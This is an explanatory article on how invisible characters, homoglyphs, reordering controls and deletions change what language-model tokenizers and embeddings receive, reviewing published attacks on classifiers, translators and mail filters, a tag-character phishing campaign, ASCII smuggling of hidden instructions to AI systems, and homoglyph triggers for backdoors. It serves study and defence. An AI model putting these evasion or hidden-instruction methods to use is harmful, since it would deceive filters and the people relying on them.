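# Invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions: how each alters the token embeddings of language models

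## How text becomes token embeddings, and what an integrity attack changes

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers and display it as a sequence of shapes. Different numbers can produce the same shapes, so someone can alter a message's stored text without changing how it looks. A language model works from the stored text, so the alteration changes its input. The model splits the text into pieces, replaces each piece with a list of learned values (an embedding), and computes everything else from those lists.

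These tricks are older than the language models they affect. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) recounts that in July 2000 scammers collected passwords with the address paypaI.com, in which a capital i replaces the final lowercase L. By 2018, extortion emails contained zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen, and the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin were discussing how to handle them. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that in late 2018 phishers used such characters to hide malicious links from Microsoft's Office 365. The paper lists 24 of these characters and examines how they affect machine-learning systems that process text.

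In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested invisible characters, homoglyphs (look-alike letters), reorderings and deletions on working systems. They proposed that each kind of change alters the embeddings in its own way, which degrades the model's answers. Judging that explanation requires following a text from stored numbers to embeddings, because the software along the way can undo a change or make it worse.

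### Code points, bytes and glyphs

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns every character a number called its code point, written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal number. The sentence "Send money to account 1234", an example from *Bad Characters*, is a sequence of 26 code points. Capital S is U+0053, the space is U+0020, and the digits 1 to 4 are U+0031 to U+0034. Code points go up to U+10FFFF, the maximum valid value given in Go's *Package unicode*, and Unicode defined 143,859 characters at the time of *Bad Characters* in 2021.

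Computers store and send code points as bytes, usually in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per code point. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and the space take one byte each, so the example takes 26 bytes, beginning with 53 65 6E 64 for "Send". A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a zero-width space takes three.

According to Boucher, software displays text by decoding the bytes into code points, looking up the characters, carrying out the effect of any control characters, and drawing each character with the glyph (shape) that the current font provides. Two of these steps lose information. A font may use the same glyph for two code points, as most do for the Latin and the Cyrillic a, and control characters act on their neighbours but leave no mark of their own. A reader therefore cannot recover the code points from the displayed glyphs.

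The altered version of the example is "Send money to account " followed by the control character U+202E and then "4321". U+202E is the right-to-left override, which exists for documents that mix scripts such as Arabic and English. It makes display software draw the following characters from right to left, so the screen shows account 1234. The stored text has 27 code points and 29 bytes, and its digits are in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. When Boucher and colleagues put it through an English-to-French translation system, the French sentence named account 4321. This translates the stored text correctly, but anyone who followed it would send the money to the wrong account.

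Fonts limit what an attacker can hide. Unicode includes the ancient script Linear B, but few fonts do, and most software draws a visible box for a character without a glyph. A font designer could also make zero-width characters visible, though common fonts keep them invisible, as the standard intends. The difference between displayed and stored text seems to hold up well outside the laboratory, at least for invisible characters and homoglyphs. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a check in which phone messages with these changes were sent over both SMS and its successor RCS. The altered code points arrived intact and looked identical on Android and iOS.

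### Three families of tokenizer

A tokenizer is a program that splits a string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each token its number. Tokens can be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Early systems listed whole words and replaced any word missing from the list with a single unknown token. Typical English dictionaries contain about 170,000 words, according to University of Washington's *lecture 10*, and ordinary text still contains words outside them. Modern tokenizers therefore list parts of words, but they do so in different ways, so the same hidden character can have quite different effects in each.

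One family of tokenizers uses byte-pair encoding over characters and has an unknown token for characters outside its vocabulary. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a chapter of Hugging Face's course, gives an example in which the training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The vocabulary starts with the seven letters in those words. Training then finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, which is u and g with 20 occurrences, and adds "ug" to the vocabulary. The next merge is "un" with 16 occurrences, and the one after that joins "h" and "ug" into "hug" with 15. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes "b" and "ug". "Mug" becomes the unknown token followed by "ug", because the training text had no m. Only the character outside the vocabulary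 is lost, and the characters on either side of it can still merge with their other neighbours.

In the altered bank sentence, a tokenizer of this kind would probably replace the override with an unknown token, since U+202E is rare in ordinary training text. The pieces of "4321" would follow it.

The BERT family of models uses a method called WordPiece. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, cuts there, and repeats the search on what remains. For "4321", it tries the whole string, then "432", then "43", and so on. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word, so "unaffable" becomes "un", "##aff" and "##able". If no entry fits at any point, the entire word becomes one unknown token, so a single unlisted character is enough to make the whole word unknown. With the toy vocabulary in Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, this happens to "bum" because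 "##m" is missing, even though "b" and "##u" have entries.

BERT's tokenizer cleans up text before splitting it, using rules in the source code that Google (2018) published. The rules rely on Unicode's general categories, two-letter labels that the standard assigns to every character. The code deletes the null character U+0000, the replacement character U+FFFD, and everything in categories Cc (control characters) and Cf (format characters), except the tab, newline and carriage return. It replaces those three, and everything in category Zs (space separators), with ordinary spaces. It then puts spaces around Chinese characters. The versions of BERT that ignore capitals also lower-case the text and strip accents, by separating each accented letter into a base letter and a mark and then dropping marks in category Mn. The tokenizer splits off punctuation as separate pieces before WordPiece begins.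 Any word longer than 200 characters becomes the unknown token.

The table applies these rules to characters that an attacker might use.

| Character | Code point | UTF-8 bytes | Category | BERT's clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic small a | U+0430 | D0 B0 | Ll (lower-case letter) | keeps it |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B | Cf | deletes it |
| Right-to-left override | U+202E | E2 80 AE | Cf | deletes it |
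| Backspace | U+0008 | 08 | Cc | deletes it |
| Carriage return | U+000D | 0D | Cc | turns it into a space |

So the step completely undoes the effect of a zero-width space, which would explain why invisible characters failed against the BERT model that Boucher and colleagues attacked. It doesn't help with the bank sentence, because deleting the override leaves "send money to account 4321". Every word there is ordinary and gets its usual tokens, but the account number is wrong. In a sense the clean-up makes matters worse, since it removes the only character that could have revealed the change.

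Hugging Face's library (source on docs.rs) implements these rules differently from Google's code. It also deletes code points that Unicode has not assigned (category Cn) or has reserved for private use (Co). Google's code keeps both, and WordPiece would then replace any word containing one with an unknown token. Two BERT tokenizers can therefore give the same model different input for the same text, so anyone testing an attack on BERT needs to record which tokenizer they used.

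The remaining family, byte-level pair encoding, needs no unknown token. Its vocabulary starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters and grows through merges. Every UTF-8 string consists of bytes, so every string can be encoded. GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained BERT with a different tokenizer) both use this method. GPT-2's vocabulary, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, has 50,257 entries, made up of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. The override in the bank sentence becomes the bytes E2, 80 and AE, which may stay separate or may merge if they appeared together often enough in the training text. A single token can hold a fragment of a character, according to Sebastian Raschka's *tokenization bpe*, and such a fragment means nothing when decoded alone. An invisible character therefore adds one to three tokens, all of them in the vocabulary.

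### Embedding lookup and attention

A token's embedding is row t of E, where t is the token's number and E is a large table of learned values. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives a small example, a model with a vocabulary of 65 characters and therefore a table of 65 rows. Training adjusts these values, but a row changes little if its token is rare in the training text.

All characters replaced by the unknown token share one row of the embedding matrix, so the model cannot distinguish an emoji from a Cyrillic letter or a control character once they have been replaced. A byte-level tokenizer keeps them distinct, so a model could in principle learn from its training text that the bytes of a zero-width space carry no meaning, though a given model may not have learned this.

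At this stage the embedding of "money" is the same in every sentence. Attention changes that by mixing information between tokens. From each token's vector (which also carries information about its position) the model computes three others by multiplying with learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i places on token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

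where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens available to token i. In BERT and RoBERTa that means the whole input; in GPT-2 it means token i and those before it. The weights are positive and add up to one. The result for token i is the weighted average of the values, zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The usual compact form, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, is

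Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Models run several such computations side by side and stack many layers of them. The output for each token is its contextual representation, the vector after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. In a model that attends in both directions, the vector for "account" in "Send money to account 4321" depends on the digits after it.

The formula shows what one stray token can do. Suppose an extra token with value v* lands somewhere in the input and token i gives it weight w. The weights must still add up to one, so all the old weights shrink by the factor 1 − w, and the new result is

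zᵢ′ = (1 − w) zᵢ + w v*

This holds exactly for one attention computation in the first layer, if we ignore that the extra token shifts every later token by one position. If w is close to zero, the extra token has almost no effect on token i. If w is large, the vector for token i moves most of the way to v*. Training determines which happens for a given token in a given model. A substitution instead replaces the original token's key and value with new ones, so a model that relied on the old value has nothing to recover it from.

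### The integrity attack and the four classes

Boucher and colleagues state the attacker's aim in a few symbols. Let f be the model, a function that takes a text x to an output f(x), which could be a translation or a label such as "toxic". The attacker looks for a perturbation p, a function that turns x into an altered text p(x). An integrity attack succeeds if

f(p(x)) ≠ f(x)

A targeted attack must meet the stricter condition f(p(x)) = t, where t is an output the attacker chose in advance. Apart from slowing the model down, those are the only goals in their scheme. The untargeted definition requires a different output, not necessarily a wrong one, so an altered text that moves a classifier from the wrong label to the right one would count as a success. In translation, any change in the wording satisfies the formula, so measuring the damage is more informative than recording whether the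 attack succeeded.

The perturbation must also stay hidden, meaning that either standard-compliant software renders x and p(x) identically, or the differences are slight enough that an average reader using common fonts would miss them.

Finally, a perturbation budget b requires dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b for some measure of distance. In their experiments, distance is the number of changes, where one change is an invisible character, a replaced letter, a swap of display order, or a visible character followed by a backspace. A swap injects ten characters, a deletion two, and an invisible-character change one. At a budget of five, reordering can therefore add fifty characters to a sentence, while the invisible-character attack adds five. This imbalance affects any comparison between the classes at equal budget.

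According to Boucher, the perturbation budget is effectively unlimited, because any number of changes to a text's encoding stay invisible, while noise in an image becomes visible as it grows. That seems right for invisible characters. I am less sure about homoglyphs, because many only resemble the letters they replace, so each further substitution gives the reader another chance to notice.

Boucher and colleagues assume the attacker has access only to the model's outputs. They search for the perturbation p with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes, recombines them and retains those that score best. For an untargeted attack on a translation model, the score is the number of single-character edits between the new output and the original.

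Their four perturbation classes are these:

- Invisible characters are valid characters that by design have no visible glyph, such as the zero-width space.
- Homoglyphs are distinct characters with the same or nearly the same glyph, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic a.
- Reorderings use control characters such as the right-to-left override to display text in an order other than the stored one.
- Deletions add characters to the stored text together with control characters, such as the backspace, that erase them from the display.

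The 2021 paper spends less than a page on why these attacks work, and Boucher's thesis repeats the explanation unchanged three years later. An invisible character between two words adds an unknown token's embedding between theirs, which stay intact. Inside a word, it may also break the word into shorter pieces. A word containing a homoglyph gets a rarer and probably worse embedding if the vocabulary contains the homoglyph, and an unknown token's embedding if not. Reordering and deletion controls have the same effects as invisible characters. With reordering, the model also processes the letters in the order they are stored, and with deletion, it also processes the letters that were supposed to be erased. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checkers, explains more briefly that the characters are outside the model's dictionary, so they become unknown tokens or the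 wrong parts of words.

This description fits tokenizers that have an unknown token and no clean-up step, but not tokenizers in general. It does not fit BERT, because BERT's published code deletes zero-width characters and reordering controls before they reach the vocabulary. It also cannot be literally true of RoBERTa, which has a byte-level tokenizer. Boucher and colleagues still successfully attacked a RoBERTa classifier, so something other than unknown tokens must have made that attack work.

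The paper's last step is to argue that each change to the embedded input degrades the model for reasons that vary from model to model. In attention-based models, the authors expect the model to treat tokens differently when there are unknown tokens around them. Their experiments could not have checked this, because the attacker sees only outputs, not attention weights. The claim is also vague, since some difference is nearly certain: the equation for zᵢ′ gives one whenever w is above zero and v* differs from zᵢ. The equation has no term for distance, so how close the unknown tokens are can matter only through what the model has learned about positions. The claim would be informative if it came with a measurement of how much weight (w) ordinary words place on an unknown token and how far their contextual representations move as a result.

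## Invisible characters between words and inside words

An invisible character adds a code point to the text and removes nothing, so every letter still reaches the tokenizer in its original order. Any damage comes from how the tokenizer handles the extra code point, which depends on its position. Between two words it mostly adds tokens, while inside a word it can also prevent the model from receiving that word's usual token.

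The table shows how each tokenizer family splits "money to", from the bank sentence, when a zero-width space (U+200B) comes after "money" and when it comes in the middle of "money". The segmentations are illustrative and assume that the vocabularies contain "money", "to", "mon" and "ey", that none has an entry for U+200B, and that the byte-level tokenizer never learned to merge that character's three bytes. The mark ␣ stands for an ordinary space that belongs to a token.

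| Tokenizer | money to | money⟨U+200B⟩ to | mon⟨U+200B⟩ey to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character pairs with an unknown token | money · to | money · unknown · to | mon · unknown · ey · to |
| WordPiece after BERT's clean-up | money · to | money · to | money · to |
| WordPiece without a clean-up | money · to | unknown · to | unknown · to |
| Byte-level pairs | ␣money · ␣to | ␣money · E2 · 80 · 8B · ␣to | ␣mon · E2 · 80 · 8B · ey · ␣to |

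### Between words

Boucher and colleagues say that an insertion between words leaves both neighbouring words intact. Only the top row of the table fits that description exactly, and even there the match isn't guaranteed. Many tokenizers of this kind mark the end of a word, so "money" on its own and the "money" in "moneyed" have different token IDs. An invisible character after the y can make the tokenizer choose the wrong ID.

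Most software does not treat a zero-width space as a space. Unicode classes it as a format character, so a program that splits text at spaces leaves it attached to the word beside it. If an attacker put one between "money" and "to", WordPiece without the clean-up would replace one of those words with the unknown token. The lost word would be "money" if the zero-width space were on that side of the ordinary space, and "to" if it were on the other side.

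For byte-level tokenizers, it also matters which side of the ordinary space the invisible character is on. GPT-2 and RoBERTa attach an ordinary space to the word that follows it, so "to" with a space and "to" without one are separate vocabulary entries with separate embeddings. A zero-width space before the ordinary space leaves the tokens of both neighbouring words unchanged. A zero-width space after it separates "to" from the ordinary space, so the model receives the entry for "to" without a space, which normally appears at the start of a text or after an opening bracket.

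Boucher and colleagues give a RoBERTa example with invisible characters both between and inside words. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud." it gave contradiction a probability of 99.8%, which fell to 0.3% with five zero-width spaces in the first sentence. One of the five splits "fool" into "fo" and "ol". The other four are at the edges of words. Three of these come between a space and the next word, so they change the tokens for "fool" and "feel" as well as adding new ones. Only the one directly after "I" leaves the neighbouring tokens unchanged. The example therefore can't show how much harm an insertion between words does when it only adds tokens, and Boucher and colleagues don't report separate figures for the two placements.

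Every added token also moves the later ones along. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token embedding, so the input for token i is

xᵢ = E[tᵢ] + P[i]

where tᵢ is the token's number and P is a second table, with one row per position. If k extra tokens come before token i, its input becomes E[tᵢ] + P[i + k]. Suppose the bank sentence has five tokens, numbered from 0, and three stray byte tokens follow "money". Then "to", "account" and "1234" move from positions 2, 3 and 4 to positions 5, 6 and 7. The distance from "money" to "to" grows from one to four, while the later words keep their distances from each other. This shift probably does little harm alone, because an added adjective has the same effect and ordinary training text is full of adjectives. The stray tokens themselves are the better suspect.

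### Inside a word

Inside a word, an invisible character also blocks merges, and the number it blocks depends on its position. In Hugging Face's toy vocabulary, which has the merges "ug", "un" and "hug", the clean word "hug" is a single token. With a zero-width space after the h, the u and the g can still merge, which gives "h", unknown, "ug". With the zero-width space after the u, none of the learned merges apply, which gives "h", "u", unknown, "g". An attacker who tries many positions, as the search by Boucher and colleagues does, can find the ones that break up a word the most.

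The pieces may be words themselves. Boucher and colleagues show this with "And I think about my father.", which Facebook's English-to-French model translates correctly as "Et je pense à mon père." They scored each translation with BLEU, which measures how many words and word sequences it shares with a reference translation, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The translation of the clean sentence scores 100.

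One invisible character after the "a" of "about" lowers the score to 19.3. The French output contains "un bout de course", roughly "the end of the road", and "bout" is the part of "about" after the invisible character. With two characters, one of them after "fat" in "father", the score is 12.4 and the output is about worry over "ma masse adipeuse", my body fat. With three, the score is 1.9 and the output is about one person's soul and another's. With five, the output is mostly the word "Et", repeated dozens of times. This is one sentence out of 500, presumably a vivid one, but the first two results are hard to explain except by the broken words.

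The attention formula shows why an insertion inside a word is harder to resist than one between words. Suppose token i gives weight a to "money", whose value is v, and let r be the weighted average of the values of all the other tokens. The clean result is

zᵢ = a v + (1 − a) r

After the split, the pieces stand where the word stood. If they receive a total weight b and their weighted average value is u, the result becomes

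zᵢ′ = b u + (1 − b) r

This has the same limits as the equation for a single stray token, and token i must also lie outside the damaged word. If a model has learned to give unknown tokens no weight, a stray unknown token between words changes nothing, provided the neighbours are intact. But if the whole of "money" has become an unknown token, b is zero and zᵢ′ = r, so everything "money" contributed is lost.

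Pieces such as "mon" and "ey" give the model more usable information. Models often process rare words in pieces, and later layers can combine those pieces into something like a whole word. Their success with "mon", three stray bytes and "ey" depends on whether the training text contained anything similar.

### Pajola and Conti's experiments in 2021

Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti of the University of Padua made the first careful measurements in *Fall of Giants*. They began with the fact that every text-processing system must either drop items outside its vocabulary or map them to the unknown token. The consequences differ between word and character vocabularies. Their example is "I hate this album" with a zero-width character between the letters of "hate".

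| Vocabulary | Unrecognised items dropped | Unrecognised items mapped to the unknown token |
|---|---|---|
| Words (whole sentence) | I · this · album | I · unknown · this · album |
| Characters ("hate" only) | h · a · t · e | h · unknown · a · unknown · t · unknown · e |

When "hate" contains an invisible character, a system that drops unrecognised words loses the only word that conveys the feeling. The attack fails if the system drops unrecognised characters instead, because this restores "hate". BERT's clean-up also restores the word, although BERT's vocabulary consists of word pieces.

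Pajola and Conti then trained six models to label tweets as positive or negative, using a collection of 1.6 million. Four were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one item at a time, with vocabularies of 25,000 words or 100 characters. The other two were linear classifiers that use runs of up to three words or up to five characters. To attack the models, they used VADER, a free program that scores the sentiment of words, to find the negative words in each negative tweet. They then inserted a zero-width space either in the middle of each of these words or between every two adjacent letters. About 75,000 negative test tweets contained a word to alter.

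The table gives the percentage of these tweets that each model labelled positive. The "clean" column shows the models' ordinary mistakes, so the damage is the increase over that column.

| Model | Vocabulary | Unrecognised items | Clean | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Characters | dropped | 12.06 | 22.15 | 29.63 |
| Linear | Words | dropped | 14.94 | 20.88 | 27.12 |
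| Recurrent | Characters | dropped | 5.27 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Recurrent | Characters | unknown token | 7.57 | 12.53 | 21.34 |
| Recurrent | Words | dropped | 6.93 | 37.75 | 37.19 |
| Recurrent | Words | unknown token | 6.25 | 37.29 | 36.62 |

For the recurrent networks with word vocabularies, a single invisible character per negative word raises the error rate by about 31 points. Further characters add nothing, since the network has already lost the word. Whether the network drops the word or replaces it with the unknown token makes almost no difference. Pajola and Conti conclude that models with unknown tokens are generally more vulnerable, but only the character-based networks support this. In those networks, the unknown token raises the error rate by 5 points with one insertion per word and by 14 with an insertion in every gap, so the harm grows with the number of unknown tokens. Since every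 original letter is still present, this is the clearest support in the early work for the idea that unknown tokens do damage by themselves.

The recurrent network that drops unrecognised characters fully resists both attacks, as the theory predicts, with an error rate of 3.72% under each. The theory also predicts the same rate on clean tweets, but the rate there is 5.27%. The attack program splits each tweet into words and rejoins them, which may alter spacing or punctuation, so differences of one or two percentage points elsewhere in the table are not very reliable.

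The linear classifier with a character vocabulary also drops whatever it doesn't recognise, yet its error rate more than doubles, probably because it forms runs of characters before looking them up. With a zero-width space in the middle of "hate", the runs "hat", "ate" and "hate" never form, and dropping the unfamiliar runs afterwards does not restore them. Deleting an invisible character helps only if it happens before the software groups the letters.

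No attack in the table raised the error rate above 40%. Pajola and Conti attribute this partly to their method, which alters only words that are negative in isolation, while a tweet's tone often comes from several words together. They also did not try to tune the positions to the model under attack.

They then tested twelve commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 1,094 hateful sentences, each with at least one negative word. The attacker needed no knowledge of the models. The next table gives the median result for eleven of the services. For the toxicity and sentiment services, this is the service's own score for the sentence, and a lower number means the attack hid more of the hate. For the remaining rows, it is the similarity between the outputs for the clean and the altered sentence, so a perfectly resistant service would score 1.

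| Service | Measure | Clean | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | negativity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | negativity | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | negativity | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
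| Microsoft Text Analytics | negativity | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| IBM Tone Analyzer | shared emotions | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Amazon Translate | translation overlap | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| IBM Language Translator | translation overlap | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Google Translate | translation overlap | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | translation overlap | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The twelfth service, IBM's Personality Insights, inferred one personality profile from a collection of sentences. Inserting one invisible character per word changed two of the five traits, and inserting them between all letters pushed every trait's score close to zero.

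Pajola and Conti counted every service except Amazon Comprehend as vulnerable, eleven of the twelve. Eight were strongly vulnerable, while the two toxicity detectors and Amazon Translate showed only slight damage. The threshold is low, since any shift in the scores makes a service vulnerable. A website that blocked comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective would still have blocked the median sentence under either attack. Other results, such as the fall in Microsoft's negativity score from 0.95 to 0.05, would count as vulnerability under any reasonable threshold.

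Pajola and Conti's best-known example is "I wanna kill you", which Google Translate turned into "ti voglio bene", Italian for "I love you". The input had 31 characters, of which 16 were visible. They had not aimed for this translation and could not control the output.

They inferred from the results that the resistant services probably used character vocabularies and dropped unrecognised items. This fits their controlled tests, but they could not inspect how the services worked, and they say they cannot explain why one character per word disrupted Google's and Microsoft's translators but not Amazon's and IBM's.

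The scores describe the services as they were in 2021, and Pajola and Conti told all four companies about the flaw when they submitted the paper. Word pieces and bytes have since replaced lists of 25,000 whole words, and a byte-level tokenizer needs neither of the two routes. How a model handles an invisible character then depends on its training. The effects of inserting many such characters into the input of large models are a separate subject. Invisible characters still work against some systems, and *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* includes them among the attacks that deceived spam detectors in 2026.

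### Why invisible characters failed against three BERT models

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues attacked: IBM's toxicity classifier, an emotion classifier, and an entity recogniser (a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations). These models were still vulnerable to other classes of perturbation, which fooled the entity recogniser in up to 90.2% of targeted attempts.

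Boucher and colleagues suggested that the models may have learned to cope with invisible characters from examples in their training data, or that the tokenizer may have ignored the characters. They thought the tokenizer explanation more likely in their passage on toxicity, but mentioned both in their final discussion without choosing.

The models' origins answer most of the question. According to Model Asset eXchange's *max toxic comment classifier*, IBM's classifier builds on the English BERT-Base model that ignores capitals, and uses Hugging Face's BERT code. The entity recogniser is a BERT-Large model that keeps capitals. The emotion classifier is a DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and uses BERT's tokenizer.

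The attack used only three invisible characters: the zero-width space, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D). All three belong to Unicode category Cf. Google's BERT code deletes characters in this category before it splits text on spaces or looks up tokens in the vocabulary, and Hugging Face's Python port does the same. Hugging Face's newer library also deletes them by default, according to the docs.rs documentation for *tokenizers 0.22.2*. The implementations handle rarer categories differently, but all of them delete the zero-width characters.

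So "money" with a zero-width space in it gives these models the same token numbers as "money" without one, and the embeddings and everything the model computes from them are also the same. In the notation of the integrity attack, f(p(x)) = f(x) for every perturbation p built from those three characters, so a budget of five perturbations has no more effect than a budget of one. Inserting a large number of these characters into a word doesn't help the attacker either, because BERT's tokenizer deletes them before it checks whether the word is too long to tokenize.

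The models could not have learned to ignore zero-width characters from their training data, because the tokenizer removed those characters from the training text too. A model that had learned to discount strange tokens would also usually still change its scores a little, whereas deletion leaves them exactly the same. Boucher and colleagues report no effect, which fits deletion. They did not print the token sequences, so this explanation relies on published code and assumes that the three models ran with its usual settings.

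It also means that they overstate the problem when they write that systems are unlikely to handle these perturbations gracefully "regardless of the tokenizer or dictionary used". Three of their own models handled one of the four classes perfectly because of a few lines of code that Google wrote, according to its comment, to remove invalid characters and clean up whitespace.

The protection is narrower than the null results suggest, because some invisible characters fall outside the Unicode categories it covers. Variation selectors, which choose between styles of the same character (U+FE0F selects the colourful version of an emoji), are in category Mn, together with accents. BERT models that ignore capitals strip this category, so they would probably recover "money" from this insertion too. Models that keep capitals do not strip it by default, so an entity recogniser of this type would keep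 the selector, and the whole word would probably become the unknown token. Boucher and colleagues did not include such characters in their search, so their result for the entity recogniser covers only three code points.

### Phishing mail with invisible tag characters

In 2026, criminals inserted invisible characters inside words on a very large scale. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes an email campaign offering business loans and credit lines, which Microsoft's security researchers found in the company's mail-filtering data. The senders split words such as "funding" with a tag character, U+E0020, so the stored text was "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding" but the recipient still saw "funding".

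The tag characters occupy the range from U+E0000 to U+E007F and include an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character. Unicode added them to embed labels in text, such as the name of its language, though the Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* now deprecates that use. They became notorious for ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker uses them to write instructions that people don't see and an AI system may follow. In the phishing emails that Microsoft's researchers sampled, the tag character served only as a separator, as the zero-width space had in older spam.

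According to Microsoft, a mail classifier's tokenizer might split "funding" with a tag character after "fun" into "fun", an unexpected character and "ding", or it might emit rare or unknown pieces. If the software removes the character first, "funding" stays intact. These possibilities largely match how different tokenizers behave. A character-pair tokenizer would put an unknown token between the two halves, while BERT's clean-up would delete the tag character because it is in category Cf, like the zero-width space. In a byte-level tokenizer, the tag character U+E0020 takes four bytes (F3, A0, 80 and A0), so it can add up to four tokens, compared with at most three for a zero-width space. A simple keyword filter would miss the word because the letters of "funding" are no longer next to each other in the stored text.

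The researchers found the campaign by accident, using a rule they had written to detect emails with hidden instructions to AI systems. At first the rule flagged every message with a tag character, including harmless ones with the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because Unicode encodes those three emoji with tag characters. After they excluded the flags, most of the remaining messages came from security software and from researchers testing the technique. Then the daily count jumped from roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million on 9 February. It peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February.

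About 96% of the volume the rule flagged came from finance-themed sender domains, 148 of them on the first day. Traffic almost stopped at weekends. Weekday volume had dropped by about 80% by late March, and the high-volume phase ended after 15 May, though a little traffic continued until mid-June. The wider campaign started before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

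These numbers are counts of messages that contained the characters. They don't show how many messages got past a filter because of them, so they don't establish that the technique was effective. Microsoft says its other defences, including sender reputation, link reputation and machine-learning classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. If that share held on the busiest day, the hidden character could have made a difference for fewer than 24,000 messages. Microsoft did not compare the emails with identical ones that lacked the character, so this figure is only an upper limit.

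ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that relayed most of the mail, told Microsoft that its moderation system reaches the same verdict on messages with and without invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious in itself. The second measure rarely flags legitimate mail, where tag characters hardly ever occur outside the three flag emoji. A filter can therefore treat the characters that hide a word from a classifier as evidence against the sender, as long as it looks for them before a clean-up step deletes them.

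## Homoglyphs: letters that look alike but are encoded differently

A homoglyph replaces a code point in the text, whereas an invisible character adds one. An attacker can, for example, replace the first Latin a (U+0061) in "paypal" with a Cyrillic а (U+0430). The word still has six code points, but it grows from six bytes to seven in UTF-8 because the Cyrillic letter takes two. Deleting the offending character would repair a word that contains a zero-width space, but here it leaves "pypal". To recover the original, software must replace the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one it resembles.

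Boucher and colleagues report in *Bad Characters* that in 2021 Google Translate's English-to-Russian system correctly turned "paypal" into "PayPal". When a Cyrillic letter replaced its Latin lookalike in the input, the system produced "папа", Russian for "dad".

### Unicode's lists of look-alikes

The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of look-alikes with its technical report on security. One contains characters that fonts should draw with the same glyph. The other, the confusables list, contains characters that readers are likely to mix up even if the glyphs differ a little, and maps each one to a prototype. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2021) reproduces some of the entries whose prototype is the Latin e, including the Cyrillic е (U+0435), the Abkhasian letter che (U+04BD) and the estimated sign ℮ (U+212E) used on European food packaging.

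Most readers would notice an estimated sign (℮) in the middle of a word, so the choice of list affects how easily they can spot an attack. Boucher and colleagues used the stricter list. As a check, they also ran an image of every character in the font Unifont through an image-recognition network and grouped the characters with similar outputs. The groups were close to Unicode's own.

Most web browsers guard against look-alikes in addresses by converting foreign letters to Punycode, an encoding that uses only ASCII characters. A browser shows "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters as "xn--pypl-53dc", which should warn a careful reader, but ordinary text has no such safeguard.

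### "paypal" in the three tokenizer families

The table shows how each tokenizer family splits "paypal" when an attacker replaces the first a. The segmentations are illustrative and assume that the vocabularies contain "pay", "pal" and the single Latin letters, but not "paypal". A byte-level tokenizer has an entry for Cyrillic а only if training merged its two bytes, D0 and B0.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Altered, а has an entry | Altered, а has no entry |
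|---|---|---|---|
| Character pairs with an unknown token | pay · pal | p · а · y · pal | p · unknown · y · pal |
| WordPiece after BERT's clean-up | pay · ##pal | p · ##а · ##y · ##pal | unknown |
| Byte-level pairs | pay · pal | p · а · y · pal | p · D0 · B0 · y · pal |

Every altered version loses "pay", and all but one keep "pal", an English word unrelated to payments, much as "bout" was left over from "about" in the French translation. If the attacker replaces the second "a" instead, the text can keep "pay" but not "pal". Replacing both removes both pieces.

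BERT's clean-up leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because it is an ordinary lower-case letter. The BERT versions that ignore capitals also strip accents, so they would turn é into e, but the Cyrillic letter has no accent to strip. The three BERT models that were immune to zero-width characters therefore had no protection against homoglyphs, and the attack by Boucher and colleagues fooled them.

Homoglyphs can disrupt WordPiece the most, because a single character missing from its vocabulary turns the whole word into an unknown token. Li and colleagues showed this with Hugging Face's BERT tokenizer by replacing three neighbouring characters with look-alikes at the beginning, middle or end of a short sentence. Each time, the word with the look-alikes became a single unknown token and the other words kept their usual tokens. The last word is normally split into two tokens, and one unknown token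 replaced both. Li and colleagues wanted to plant triggers in training data, and the unknown token was suitable because a model can easily learn to tell it apart from ordinary words.

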